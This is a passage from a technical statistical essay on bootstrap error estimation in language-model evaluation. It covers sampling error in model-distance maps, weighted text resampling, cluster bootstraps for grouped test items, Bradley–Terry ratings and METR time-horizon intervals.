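Kurtosis is high when a few texts have much larger differences than the rest. Suppose the differences between two models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 nats on 9,990 texts, and are 300 nats on ten others, with five favoring each model. The 9,990 ordinary texts add 999,000 to the squared distance and the ten extreme ones add 900,000, so 0.1% of the texts contribute 47% of the total. The kurtosis is about 225, and the relative error is 15%.

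Counting the extreme texts gives the same figure. Their number in a resample varies around 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, or 32%. They make up 47% of the distance, so the distance varies by about 32% of 47%, or 15%. In general, a distance between two models is about as uncertain as a random count with an expected value of N/(k − 1), which is 5,000 for a bell curve, 204 for a kurtosis of 50, and 45 here. When a single text makes up almost the whole distance, k is close to N and the relative error is close to 100%.

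Clipping reduces the relative error. If a floor reduced the ten extreme differences from 300 to 100 nats, the kurtosis would fall to about 11 and the relative error to 3.1%. The squared distance per text would also fall, from 190 to 110. The clipped distance is more precise, but it leaves out most of the contribution from the texts on which the models differ most.

The bootstrap fails if the evaluation set contains none of the extreme texts. Suppose that one text in 10,000 has a difference of 500 nats and the rest are as before. The population value of the squared distance per text is then 125, of which 25 comes from the rare texts. About 37% of evaluation sets contain no such text. A researcher with one of those sets would estimate the squared distance at about 100, with a relative error of 1.4%, although the estimate is 20% too low. Hesterberg warns more generally that the bootstrap may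 work poorly when a statistic depends on a small number of observations.

### Sets of other sizes

What would the error be with only 2,500 texts, or with 40,000? Let τ²ₙ be the conditional variance for a resample of n texts. The formula above gives (k − 1)/n as the squared relative error, with the same k for every n, so

τ²ₙ = (N/n) τ²_N.

The error of a distance thus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as the error of an accuracy gap does. The table shows the relative error for three values of the kurtosis.

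| Texts (n) | k = 3 | k = 50 | k = 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.3% | 31% | 67% |
| 2,500 | 2.8% | 14% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 7.0% | 15% |
| 40,000 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 7.5% |

The *n-out-of-N bootstrap* draws n texts with replacement from a set of N. Resampling from 10,000 texts can therefore estimate the error of a set of 2,500. For 2,500 texts drawn directly from the population, the squared relative error of the distance would be (k₀ − 1)/2,500, where k₀ is the kurtosis in the population. Drawing 2,500 from the 10,000 texts gives (k − 1)/2,500, where k is the kurtosis in the 10,000 texts. The denominator is the number of draws in both cases, so the 10,000 texts serve only to estimate k₀. They do so better than 2,500 texts could, because kurtosis depends on rare texts that a small set is likely to miss.

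Drawing only 2,500 texts per trial saves time, but the scatter across trials is then twice the sampling error of the full set. Multiplying the scatter by √(n/N), where n is the number of texts drawn per trial and N is the number in the full set, corrects this.

The formula still makes two approximations. It assumes independent draws, although the real evaluation set has no repeated texts. Correcting for this would lower the standard error by less than 0.1%, because 10,000 texts are only 0.18% of the population. The formula also assumes that the centring stays the same from trial to trial, which is not quite true.

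### Recentring in each trial

In a real trial, the program subtracts each model's mean over the redrawn texts, and these means differ slightly from those over the original 10,000. Oyama, Kishino and colleagues treat the difference as negligible, so that the resampled distances average exactly to the observed one. To test this, let v be the observed squared distance per text. After recentring, the distance in a trial is

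(mean of δ² over the n drawn texts) − (mean of δ over the n drawn texts)².

The first term averages v. The second term is the square of a mean of n draws, each with variance v, and therefore averages v/n. So recentring lowers the distance by a fraction 1/n on average.

The observed distance is too low for the same reason. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) derive the exact bias for a more general case in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*. With one response per prompt, the bias is also 1/N of the population value.

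With 10,000 texts, this bias is 0.01%, compared with a relative error of at least 1.4% in the examples above. The bias is larger for smaller resamples and reaches 10% at n = 10, the smallest size in the experiments. But the random error is then so large that the bias still hardly matters. For bell-curve differences at that size, the formula gives a relative error of 44.7%, and the exact value with recentring is 43.6%. The bias also lowers all distances by the same proportion, so it does not change which models are closest to each other.

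The error measure for model distances should divide by n rather than n − 1, because it compares the bootstrap values with the observed one. Dividing by n − 1 removes the bias but can make that comparison misleading. Hesterberg bootstrapped the ordinary sample variance of ten numbers, which uses n − 1 and is unbiased. The observed value was 1.95 and the bootstrap values averaged 1.76, as if the estimate were 10% too low. The mismatch arises because the bootstrap treats the ten numbers as a whole population, whose variance is calculated by dividing by 10, while the observed value was calculated by dividing by 9. Hesterberg notes that the bootstrap standard error does not have this problem, because it never compares the bootstrap values with the observed one.

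### Skewness and intervals

Squared differences cannot be negative, and a few of them are very large, so their distribution is strongly skewed to the right. If δ follows a normal distribution, the skewness of δ² is 2.83. Averaging over n texts reduces the skewness by a factor of √n, so the distribution of the bootstrap values approaches a normal distribution slowly as n grows.

Hesterberg calculated that for data from an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, the usual 95% t interval needs about 5,000 observations before the miss rate on each side is within 10% of the correct 2.5%. This number is proportional to the square of the skewness. Squares of normally distributed differences have a skewness of 2.83, so they need about 5,000 × (2.83/2)², or 10,000, observations, which is the size of the evaluation set. Percentile intervals need a little less than half as many, because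 their error from skewness is about two-thirds as large.

Extreme texts raise the requirement to far more texts than is practical. In the example with ten texts at 300 nats, the skewness of δ² is about 31, and the same calculation requires 1.2 million texts. The standard error is still a fair measure of the typical deviation, but when an interval of 1.96 standard errors to either side misses the true value, it will usually be too low.

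This happens because the distance and its standard error depend on the same few extreme texts. An evaluation set with fewer of these texts than average gives a distance and a standard error that are both too small, so the interval doesn't reach the true value. A set with more than average gives a large distance and a wide interval, which usually includes the true value. A correct interval therefore has to extend further upwards than downwards. The percentile interval does this, but Hesterberg shows that in large samples it has only about a third of the asymmetry needed.

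Another advantage of the percentile interval is that it is consistent whether people report the distance or its square. Squaring the endpoints of the interval for the distance gives exactly the interval for the squared distance. An interval built from the standard error lacks this property, so the choice of scale can change whether it includes a given value. Relative errors also depend on the scale, so a 7% error in the squared distance is about a 3.5% error in the distance.

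### A second set of 10,000 texts

Resampling one evaluation set cannot replace drawing another. Oyama, Kishino and colleagues drew a second set of 10,000 different texts from the Pile, picked 100 of the 1,018 models at random, and computed the distances between all 4,950 pairs on the new texts. The correlation with the distances on the original texts was 0.997.

This shows that the map does not depend much on which 10,000 chunks they drew. It is less informative about the size of the error, because a common factor does not affect a correlation. If the second set had simply made every distance 20% larger, the correlation would have been perfect. Such a factor is plausible, since one unusual text can increase many distances at once.

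A correlation also depends mostly on the largest distances. The estimated divergence between Llama-3-8B and one of its fine-tuned versions is 7 nats, while Google's coding model codegemma-2b is about 1,650 nats from its nearest neighbour. If that 7 had doubled to 14 on the new texts, the correlation would have been the same to three decimal places. But a researcher who wants to know whether one model descends from another cares most about these small distances.

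The correlation gives a rough estimate of the error in the distances. If the distances have an independent relative error e on each set, and their standard deviation across pairs is about equal to their mean, the correlation is 1/(1 + 2e²). A correlation of 0.997 then gives an e of about 4%, which would fit a kurtosis of around 16. This estimate leaves out any error that all pairs share.

The two sets could have provided a direct test of the bootstrap. If the bootstrap is accurate, the difference between a pair's two distances, divided by √2 times the bootstrap standard error, should have a typical size of about 1 over many pairs. A larger value would mean that the bootstrap underestimates the sampling error, which one would expect for pairs with high kurtosis. The test would have needed no more model runs than the correlation did.

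Both sets also come from the same population. A larger share of code would change the distances between coding models, and Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest adding code to see those models in more detail. Neither the second set nor the bootstrap measures how large that change would be.

### Prompts and responses

People mostly use language models by prompting them, so the distribution of responses to a prompt often matters more than the distribution of free-standing texts. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira extended the method to this case. Each model's vector contains the log-likelihoods it assigns to the responses in 10,000 fixed prompt-response pairs, given the prompts. The responses come from a public dataset, so the models don't have to generate any. Under the same closeness condition, half the variance of the difference between two vectors approximates the KL divergence between the models'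 response distributions, averaged over prompts. The main map has 552 models.

The sampling error now has two sources, the choice of prompts and the choice of responses. With N prompts and M responses to each, the variance of the squared distance per response, calculated without centring, is

V_between/N + V_within/(NM).

Here V_between measures how much the expected squared difference varies from prompt to prompt, and V_within measures how much the squared difference varies among responses to the same prompt. If the two are equal, 10,000 prompts with one response each give a variance 5.5 times smaller than 1,000 prompts with ten responses each. For a fixed number of responses, one response per prompt is therefore best. Miller's advice to collect repeated answers applies to benchmarks where extra questions are hard to get.

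Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira bootstrapped the distances between eight chat models by resampling the 10,000 prompts. They did the same for a semantic distance, which measures the similarity between vectors that a separate program produces to represent the meaning of each response. They found that the KL estimates were at least comparable in stability to the semantic ones, although the semantic distance used ten responses per prompt from each model.

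The experiment also included a more direct test of the KL approximation than the earlier ones. Each model wrote a response to every prompt, and the other models scored it, which gives an estimate of the divergence from its definition. The rank correlation between these estimates and the distances from the vectors was 0.94 for the eight models. For a more varied group of 24 models and 1,000 prompts, it was 0.83 overall, 0.91 for pairs from the same model family and 0.78 for pairs from different families. These results are consistent with the approximation getting worse as models differ more. The bootstrap intervals do not include this error because it is present in every trial.

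Most of the other intervals in the paper come from resampling models rather than prompts. For example, the researchers changed the prompts in two ways, by repeating them and by adding "Let's think step by step." The change in a model's average log-likelihood from both edits together was close to the sum of the two separate changes, with a correlation of 0.987 across the 552 models (interval 0.959 to 0.995). This interval estimates how the correlation would vary with a different selection of models and the same 10,000 prompts. It is probably too narrow even for that, because many of the models are variants of the same few base models and so are not independent.

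## Estimating distances from a reduced set of texts

Adding a model to the map requires running it on all 10,000 texts, which takes a lot of computation when hundreds of new models appear. To reduce this, Oyama and colleagues draw n texts with replacement from the 10,000, as they did to estimate the error, and run the new model only on those. A text drawn three times needs only one run, so the amount of computation depends on the number of distinct texts, d. They aim to keep d small without losing much accuracy in the squared distances, which approximate the KL divergence.

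### Two errors that add as squares

Let D† be the squared distance between two models in the population, D the distance on the 10,000 texts and D* the distance on the redrawn texts, all on the same scale. The error of the redrawn distance has two parts:

D* − D† = (D* − D) + (D − D†).

The difference D* − D is the *resampling error*, whose typical size is the conditional error. The difference D − D† is the sampling error of the 10,000 texts. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

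E[(D* − D†)²] = E[(D* − D)²] + 2E[(D* − D)(D − D†)] + E[(D − D†)²].

The middle term is zero. For any fixed set of 10,000 texts, D − D† is constant, and D* − D averages zero over the redraws because the redrawn distances centre on D. Their product therefore averages zero for each set, and so also over all sets.

This works even if the two errors are dependent. For example, an evaluation set with several extreme texts tends to have both a large resampling error and a large sampling error. The redrawn distances only have to average D, which they do apart from a tiny bias caused by recentring.

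The squares of the two errors add, so a resampling error of 4% and a sampling error of 4% give a total error of 5.7%. Redrawing more texts shrinks the resampling error toward zero, but the total error can't fall below the sampling error from the 10,000 texts.

### Drawing every text with equal probability

Let τ² be the conditional variance for a resample of N = 10,000 texts. By the scaling law, n draws have a variance of (N/n)τ², so the total squared error is

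τ² × (1 + N/n).

With 10,000 draws, this is 2τ², and the error is √2 times that of the original set. A set of m fresh texts from the population would have a squared error of (N/m)τ². The two are equal when

1/m = 1/N + 1/n,

so 10,000 draws are worth 5,000 fresh texts. But they contain 10,000 × (1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰), or about 6,320, distinct texts. The researcher pays for 6,320 texts and gets the accuracy of 5,000.

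The duplicates cause this loss, because counting some texts two or three times adds noise. Counting each of the 6,320 texts once would avoid it, since a random subset of a random sample is also a random sample from the population. Any more complex scheme should therefore have to outperform a plain subset with the same number of texts. Oyama and colleagues use the right baseline, the error of m fresh texts.

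The same equation gives the number of draws needed for a chosen accuracy, n = mN/(N − m). Matching the accuracy of 500 fresh texts takes 527 draws, and matching 2,500 takes 3,334. Rounded up to the next hundred, these are 600 and 3,400 draws, which contain about 582 and 2,882 distinct texts. Oyama and colleagues report 582 and 2,877. Without rounding, the 527 draws would contain about 513 distinct texts, so most of the 82 extra texts in the first case come from the 100-draw step between values of n.

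### Drawing informative texts more often

Sampling texts with equal probability wastes many draws on texts that are about equally predictable for all the models and so add almost nothing to any distance. Weighted resampling gives each text s its own probability πₛ and weights each draw by 1/(nπₛ) to correct for this. A text with ten times the usual probability is drawn ten times as often, on average, and each draw counts a tenth as much.

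The correction keeps the estimate unbiased for any choice of probabilities, provided that every text on which the models differ has some chance of selection. One draw contributes, on average,

Σ πₛ × δₛ²/(nπₛ) = D/n,

and n draws add up to D. If a text comes up c times, its total weight is c/(nπₛ). The program uses the same weights when it subtracts each model's mean.

The probabilities therefore affect only the variance, (1/n) Σ δₛ⁴/πₛ − D²/n. For a single pair of models, making πₛ proportional to δₛ² reduces the variance to zero, so one draw would give the exact distance. This isn't practical, because computing those probabilities requires every δₛ², which already determines the distance. The same probabilities must also work for more than half a million pairs, and for models that don't exist yet.

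Oyama and colleagues tried two compromises. Let qᵢ(s) be model i's log-likelihood for text s after subtracting the model's average and then the text's average.

- *Length-squared (LS) sampling* makes πₛ proportional to Σ qᵢ(s)², the sum over all models. This is proportional to the variance of the log-likelihood across models.
- *KL sampling* makes πₛ proportional to the square root of Σ (qᵢ(s) − qⱼ(s))⁴, the sum over all pairs of models.

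LS sampling comes from numerical computing. According to *Spectral Methods for Matrices and Tensors* (2010), Frieze, Kannan and Vempala introduced it in 1998, and Drineas and Kannan applied it to matrix multiplication in 2001. LS sampling picks each column of a large matrix with probability proportional to the sum of its squared entries. Here each column is a text, and the product of the matrix with its transpose holds the inner products between all pairs of models. LS sampling minimizes the expected squared error in estimating those inner products, but the map needs distances.

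### Why KL sampling is optimal for distances

Add up the variances of all pairs of models, and let Aₛ be the sum of (qᵢ(s) − qⱼ(s))⁴ over those pairs. The only part that depends on the probabilities is

(1/n) Σ Aₛ/πₛ.

Moving a tiny amount of probability ε from text s to text t raises the sum by εAₛ/πₛ² and lowers it by εAₜ/πₜ². At the minimum, no such move can lower the sum, so Aₛ/πₛ² must be the same for every text. Therefore πₛ is proportional to √Aₛ, which is KL sampling. The sum is convex in the probabilities, so this is the global minimum.

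A little algebra shows how close the two schemes are. Each text's centred values sum to zero across the K models, so expanding the fourth power gives

Aₛ = K² × vₛ² × (2kₛ + 6),

where vₛ is the variance across models for text s and kₛ is the kurtosis across models. KL sampling therefore uses vₛ√(kₛ + 3) where LS sampling uses vₛ. If all texts had the same kurtosis, the schemes would be identical. KL sampling gives extra probability to texts on which a few models are far from the rest. A text with a kurtosis of 30 gets 2.3 times as much as a text with the same variance and a kurtosis of 3.

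### How many texts the weighting saves

Oyama and colleagues ran 100 trials for each method and resample size. They looked for the smallest resample whose total error, including the sampling error of the 10,000 texts, was no larger than that of m fresh texts. The table gives the average number of distinct texts.

| Fresh texts matched (m) | Equal probabilities | KL sampling | LS sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
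| 500 | 582 | 196 | 195 |
| 2,500 | 2,877 | 1,070 | 895 |
| 5,000 | not reached | 2,496 | 2,202 |
| 7,500 | not reached | 4,780 | 4,229 |

With equal probabilities, matching 5,000 fresh texts takes exactly 10,000 draws in theory. That was the largest number tested, so random noise in the trials was enough to prevent a match. Matching 7,500 fresh texts would take 30,000 draws.

LS sampling reached the accuracy of 5,000 fresh texts with 2,900 draws. By the two-part formula, the resampling variance of those 2,900 draws equals that of 10,000 draws with equal probabilities, so each weighted draw is as effective as about 3.4 equal-probability draws. At this ratio, 153 draws should match 500 fresh texts and 967 should match 2,500. Rounded up to 200 and 1,000, these numbers are consistent with the 195 and 895 distinct texts in the table.

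The saving shrinks at the bottom of the table because the target gets close to the accuracy of the 10,000 texts. At m = 7,500, the sampling error takes up three-quarters of the allowed squared error, which leaves a quarter for the resampling error.

The "optimal" KL sampling needs more texts than LS sampling partly because the proof minimizes the sum of squared absolute errors, which the most distant pairs dominate, while the table uses relative errors. When Oyama and colleagues switched to absolute errors, KL sampling was slightly better, needing about 3,040 distinct texts to match 5,000 fresh ones, compared with 3,340 for LS sampling. The claim that weighting halves the number of texts therefore depends on the error measure. Dividing each pair's term in Aₛ by the square of its distance would adapt the proof to relative errors.

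Another reason is that the proof is about the number of draws, while the amount of computation depends on the number of distinct texts. LS sampling concentrates more on a few texts, and repeated texts need no new computation. In 10,000 draws, it used about 5,080 distinct texts, compared with 5,240 for KL sampling. The difference is small either way, and Oyama and colleagues prefer LS sampling because it is simpler.

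### Adding 120 models to the map

These figures somewhat favour weighting, because the probabilities came from the same models whose distances the trials estimated. A new model has no influence on the choice of texts. To test this case, Oyama and colleagues split the models by date. They computed LS probabilities from the 898 models created before April 10, 2024, and drew a single sample of 2,900 texts, of which 2,192 were distinct. They then placed the other 120 models on the map using only those texts.

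On a single graphics processor, using the reduced set of texts cut the time for Meta-Llama-3-8B from 8.06 minutes to 1.84, and for the larger Phi-3-medium from 18.88 to 4.48. The speed-up was between 4.2 and 4.4 times for all five of the new models that were timed, close to the 4.6 expected from the reduction in the number of texts.

For each of the five, they also compared the distances to the 898 older models from the reduced set with those from all 10,000 texts, and the correlations were 0.996 or 0.997. This is good evidence that the reduced set can replace the full one, but it covers only the resampling error, since both sets of distances share the sampling error of the 10,000 texts. As before, a correlation would also not be affected by a common scaling error.

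The main risk is a new model that differs from the others on texts where the older models agree. Suppose that 100 such texts make up half of the squared distance between a new model and an old one, and that each has a tenth of the usual probability of being drawn. In 2,900 draws, these texts together turn up 2.9 times on average, and in about one resample in 18 none of them is drawn. The count varies by 59%, so the distance varies by about 29% from this source alone. With equal probabilities, the distance would vary by 9%. All five models tested belong to well-known families, so the test was unlikely to reveal this problem.

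A simple protection would be to set each text's sampling probability to the average of its LS probability and 1/N. In the example, this cuts the variation from 29% to about 13%. It also adds little error when the new models are ordinary. *Lectures on Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2017) shows that if every probability is at least β times its LS value, the bound on the expected squared error of the inner products grows by a factor of at most 1/β. The average is at least half the LS value, so β = ½ and the bound at most doubles.

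### Ellipses on the map

The map itself is a two-dimensional picture of vectors with 10,000 entries. Oyama and colleagues draw it with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar models close together on the page. They show the uncertainty of each model's position as an ellipse:

1. Redraw the texts, recompute the models' vectors and run t-SNE on them.
2. Shift and rotate the new map to fit the map from all 10,000 texts as closely as possible, because t-SNE maps have no natural orientation.
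3. Repeat this 100 times, which gives 100 positions for each model.
4. Draw an ellipse around each model's average position, with its size and tilt taken from the spread of the 100 positions.

If the ellipse extends one standard deviation along each axis and the positions follow a bell curve, it contains only about 39% of them. A reader who mistakes it for a 95% region will think the map is much more precise than it is.

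To compare the methods, Oyama and colleagues measured the mean squared error of each model's position relative to the full map. This error is the sum of the squared distance between the average position and the reference position (the squared bias) and the scatter around that average (the variance). The table gives the medians over the 1,018 models.

| Method | Draws | Distinct texts | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
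|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS sampling | 2,900 | 2,202 | 3.19 | 4.65 | 8.22 |
| Equal probabilities | 10,000 | 6,320 | 3.00 | 4.23 | 7.42 |
| Equal probabilities | 2,500 | 2,209 | 4.95 | 10.83 | 17.48 |

The two components don't add up to the last column because each figure is a separate median. An error of 8.22 corresponds to a typical displacement of 2.9 units, and 17.48 to 4.2 units, on a map that runs from about −40 to 40 in each direction. For about the same number of distinct texts, LS sampling halves the squared error. Its result is only 11% worse than the one from 6,320 texts.

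Even 10,000 draws with equal probabilities leave a squared bias of 3.00. On average, the redrawn distances almost exactly equal the observed ones, but t-SNE is nonlinear, so the average position can differ from the reference. For the same reason, the squares of the two errors need not add on the map. The ellipses show only how far a model moves when the texts are drawn from the same 10,000. A map from a reduced set also has the sampling error of those 10,000 texts.

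### Where the gain disappears

A model's vector can also predict its benchmark scores. Oyama and colleagues used ridge regression, which predicts a score as a weighted sum of the vector's entries and penalizes large weights. They had scores on six benchmarks for 996 models and kept models of the same type together when splitting them into training and test groups. The table gives the correlation between the models' predicted and actual average scores on the six benchmarks.

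| Draws | Equal probabilities | KL sampling | LS sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.429 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.872 | 0.857 | 0.868 |
| 1,000 | 0.925 | 0.933 | 0.919 |
| 10,000 | 0.945 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

With 100 or more draws, the methods give practically the same results. Oyama and colleagues explain that the number of distinct texts limits the regression, because each text adds one dimension to the predictor. With ten draws, weighting makes the predictions much worse. The texts with the highest variance may mostly be those on which a few models fail badly, and these texts are of little use for comparing the ability of the remaining models.

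A reduced set is therefore suited to the statistic used to set its sampling probabilities. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026), from the same research group, mentions variance-based resampling as a way to save computation but uses all 10,000 texts. Its method averages the log-likelihoods within each of 17 categories of text to decide how much of each category to train a model on. Some categories are very small, and a subset of 2,200 texts could include only a few of the 22 Enron emails.

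### Predicting which texts matter

LS sampling computes the variance for a text from the log-likelihoods of many models on that text, so it saves work on new models only after someone has scored the older ones on every text. Oyama, Kishino and colleagues (2026) instead use Predictive Importance Sampling (PredIS), which predicts the variance from features of the text itself. They tested it on 100 models and texts from 25 domains and found that the predictor generalizes well.

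They also found that a text's importance depends on its meaning as well as its length. Length should matter because a longer text has more tokens on which models can differ. Meaning is measured by the text's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content.

Prediction errors don't bias the distances, because the correcting weights use the probabilities the program used to select texts. A poor prediction only increases the variance. The bound with β applies here too, but it becomes useless if the predictor gives an important text almost no chance of selection.

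Prediction could also remove the limit on accuracy. A program that can estimate importance without running any models could draw texts directly from the population of 5.7 million, so the only error would come from the draw itself. If the predictions were as good as the measured variances, 2,900 weighted draws would be as accurate as 10,000 fresh texts. The same number of draws from the existing set can match only 5,000.

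## Choosing what to resample when texts are related

The error formulas for accuracy gaps and model distances assume the texts are independent draws from the population. When an evaluation set contains groups of related texts, such as all the sentences of one news article, redrawing them one by one underestimates the sampling error, as Koehn's results with blocks of consecutive sentences suggested. Redrawing whole groups corrects this, but requires deciding what counts as a group.

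### The inflation factor

Suppose the 1,000 questions on which model A leads by 3 points are about 100 passages, with ten questions on each. Let s² be the variance of the score difference on one question, and let ρ be the correlation between the differences on two questions about the same passage. Assume that differences from separate passages are independent.

A group of m texts contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρs² each, so the sum of its differences has variance

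m s² + m(m − 1)ρs² = m s² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With G groups, the total has G times this variance. Dividing the total by N = Gm to get the gap divides the variance by N², which leaves

variance of the gap = (s²/N) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Resampling individual texts breaks up the groups, so the variance estimate is only s²/N and omits the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the *inflation factor*. With ten questions per passage and a ρ of 0.2, this factor is 2.8. Including it raises the standard error of A's lead from 1.14 to 1.90 points, and the interval runs from −0.7 to 6.7 points instead of from 0.8 to 5.2. The 1,000 questions give about as much precision as 357 unrelated ones.

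It is tempting to make up for this by writing more questions about the same passages. The variance can also be written as

s² × (ρ/G + (1 − ρ)/N),

and the first term doesn't depend on N at all. The table shows standard errors in points, with ρ = 0.2 throughout.

| Passages | Questions per passage | Total questions | Redrawing questions | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.14 | 1.90 |
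| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 0.57 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The error falls as 1/√N only when the added questions come from new passages. With 100 passages, it never falls below 1.61 points, but the question-level bootstrap estimate keeps shrinking below that as questions are added.

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between score differences. It is usually lower than the correlation between scores because pairing cancels most of the effect of a hard passage. Grouping therefore tends to matter more for a single model's accuracy than for a paired comparison.

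If the groups have different sizes, m becomes Σ m_g²/N, where m_g is the size of group g. This is the expected size of the group containing a randomly chosen text, and a few big groups can make it much larger than the average group size.

The *cluster bootstrap* draws G groups with replacement, keeps every text in each drawn group, and recomputes the statistic. Because related texts stay together, there is no need to estimate ρ. If texts in the same group turn out to be uncorrelated, the only drawback is a noisier standard error, with a relative error of about 1/√(2G), or 7% with 100 groups.

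Groups in the population matter only if the evaluation set contains several texts from the same group. Oyama and colleagues' 10,000 text chunks came from about a million documents. If the documents were equally long, only about 50 pairs of chunks would share a document, and the inflation factor would be at most 1.01.

### Research proposals judged in pairs

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of research proposals that are clearly grouped by context. Each of the 200 contexts is a set of four related machine-learning papers. Four language models read the papers, and each proposes a small experiment and the result that would refute its hypothesis. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares the proposals two at a time without knowing which model wrote each one. Each context has four proposals and therefore six pairs, for a total of 1,200 pairs.

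The judge saw every pair in both orders, which makes 2,400 judgments. Wang and colleagues merged each pair's two judgments into one case before resampling, because counting them separately would double the apparent sample. The verdict was the same in both orders for 950 pairs, and they set the other 250 aside as order-sensitive.

To turn these results into one number per model, they used *Bradley–Terry ratings*. Each model i has a rating θᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

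P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model rated 1 higher than its opponent has about a 73% chance. The program picks the ratings that make the observed results most probable. With these ratings, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Only differences between ratings matter, so by convention the ratings average zero. A win over a strong model counts as better evidence than a win over a weak one, whereas a plain win rate counts both equally.

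Wang and colleagues ran two bootstraps of 10,000 trials each. One resampled the 1,200 pairs, and the other resampled the 200 contexts, keeping all six pairs from each. The table gives the ratings and the widths of their 95% intervals.

| Model | Rating | Width, redrawing pairs | Width, redrawing contexts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.26 | 0.268 | 0.299 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.248 | 0.302 | 22% |
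| GLM-5 | −0.73 | 0.245 | 0.311 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.28 | 0.277 | 0.333 | 20% |

The pairs within a context are related because they share proposals. If a model writes a poor proposal, it will probably lose all three of its comparisons in that context. With m = 3, the increases correspond to a ρ between about 0.12 and 0.31.

The ranking was the same in all 10,000 trials of both bootstraps, as expected given the large gaps. In the closest comparison, GLM-5 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 by 93 to 46, with 61 order-sensitive cases. That lead is about four standard errors, so widening the intervals by 27% could not reverse it. The unchanged ranking is therefore weak evidence that the choice of unit is harmless in general.

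The choice of what to resample matters more in the paper's human study, which covered only 20 contexts and 90 pairs. The bootstrap redrew cases, and 88.3% of the resulting rankings differed from the main ranking by at most one swap. Redrawing the 20 contexts instead would probably have lowered this percentage.

The published ratings also don't match the paper's description of them as based on the 950 stable cases. GPT-5.2 won 424 of its 473 stable comparisons, but the ratings imply only about 392 wins. If each order-sensitive case counts as half a win for both models, GPT-5.2 has 487.5 wins out of 600, and the ratings imply 487. The other three models fit the same pattern. Fitting the stable cases alone would give ratings of about 1.9, 1.0, −1.1 and −1.8. The models would rank in the same order, and Wang and colleagues advise against reading much into the size of the ratings.

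### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, made Bradley–Terry ratings familiar in this field. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. GPT-5.2's lead of 0.52 over Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be about 90 points there.

The analysis code that the site's developers published in 2023 resampled individual votes with replacement, refitted all the ratings each time and used percentiles of the refitted ratings as intervals. In 2024 they described the sandwich estimator, a formula that gives an interval without resampling. In their basic form, both methods treat the votes as independent.

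That is a better assumption for Arena votes than for the proposal benchmark, because most votes concern a new question and new answers. But votes by the same visitor reflect the same taste. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 votes come from people who vote once and the rest from 50 enthusiasts who vote 100 times each. Then Σ m_g²/N is about 50, although the average visitor casts only about two votes. A ρ of 0.02 would double the variance and make the true standard error about 1.4 times the reported one. Resampling visitors instead of individual votes would correct this, as would a version of the formula that adds up each visitor's contributions before squaring them.

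### Time horizons and nested groups

Groups can also contain smaller groups. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the suite that METR used until May 2026 as 228 software tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Each model tries each task several times.

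METR fits a curve to the results,

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls off with length. Each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so that big families don't dominate. METR (2026) describes the interval as a *hierarchical* or *nested* bootstrap, a method that goes back to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025):

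1. Draw task families with replacement.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts with replacement.
4. Recompute the weights, refit the curve and record h.

Redrawing tasks and attempts in steps 2 and 3 makes the interval somewhat too wide. The families drawn in step 1 already include the random variation from their tasks and attempts, so the later steps add it again, as happened earlier with questions and repeated answers. For an average over families of three tasks with a ρ of 0.3, redrawing the tasks as well makes the standard error about 14% too large. This is only a rough guide because the time horizon isn't an average, but an interval that is a little too wide is a much smaller problem than one that ignores the families.

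In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) test whether a language model can tell who receives something when a sentence names two people and one gives it to the other. Many of their prompts share a sentence template, so their bootstrap redraws templates and then prompts within each template. An intervention on the models improved the stricter of two measures in all four cases, but the interval was entirely above zero in only two. Dahiya and Blondin therefore base their general conclusion on the other measure, whose four intervals all exclude zero.

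The intervals for recent time horizons are very wide. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and those for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
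| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 3.4 |

The main limit is the number of long tasks. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%, so it depends mostly on the tasks near that point, and only 5 of the 228 take humans 16 hours or more. If those five belong to five different families, about 6% of trials will draw no more than one of those families, and step 2 can leave out more long tasks. The curve then has almost no data at the long end, and h can be far longer than the longest task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* accordingly warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

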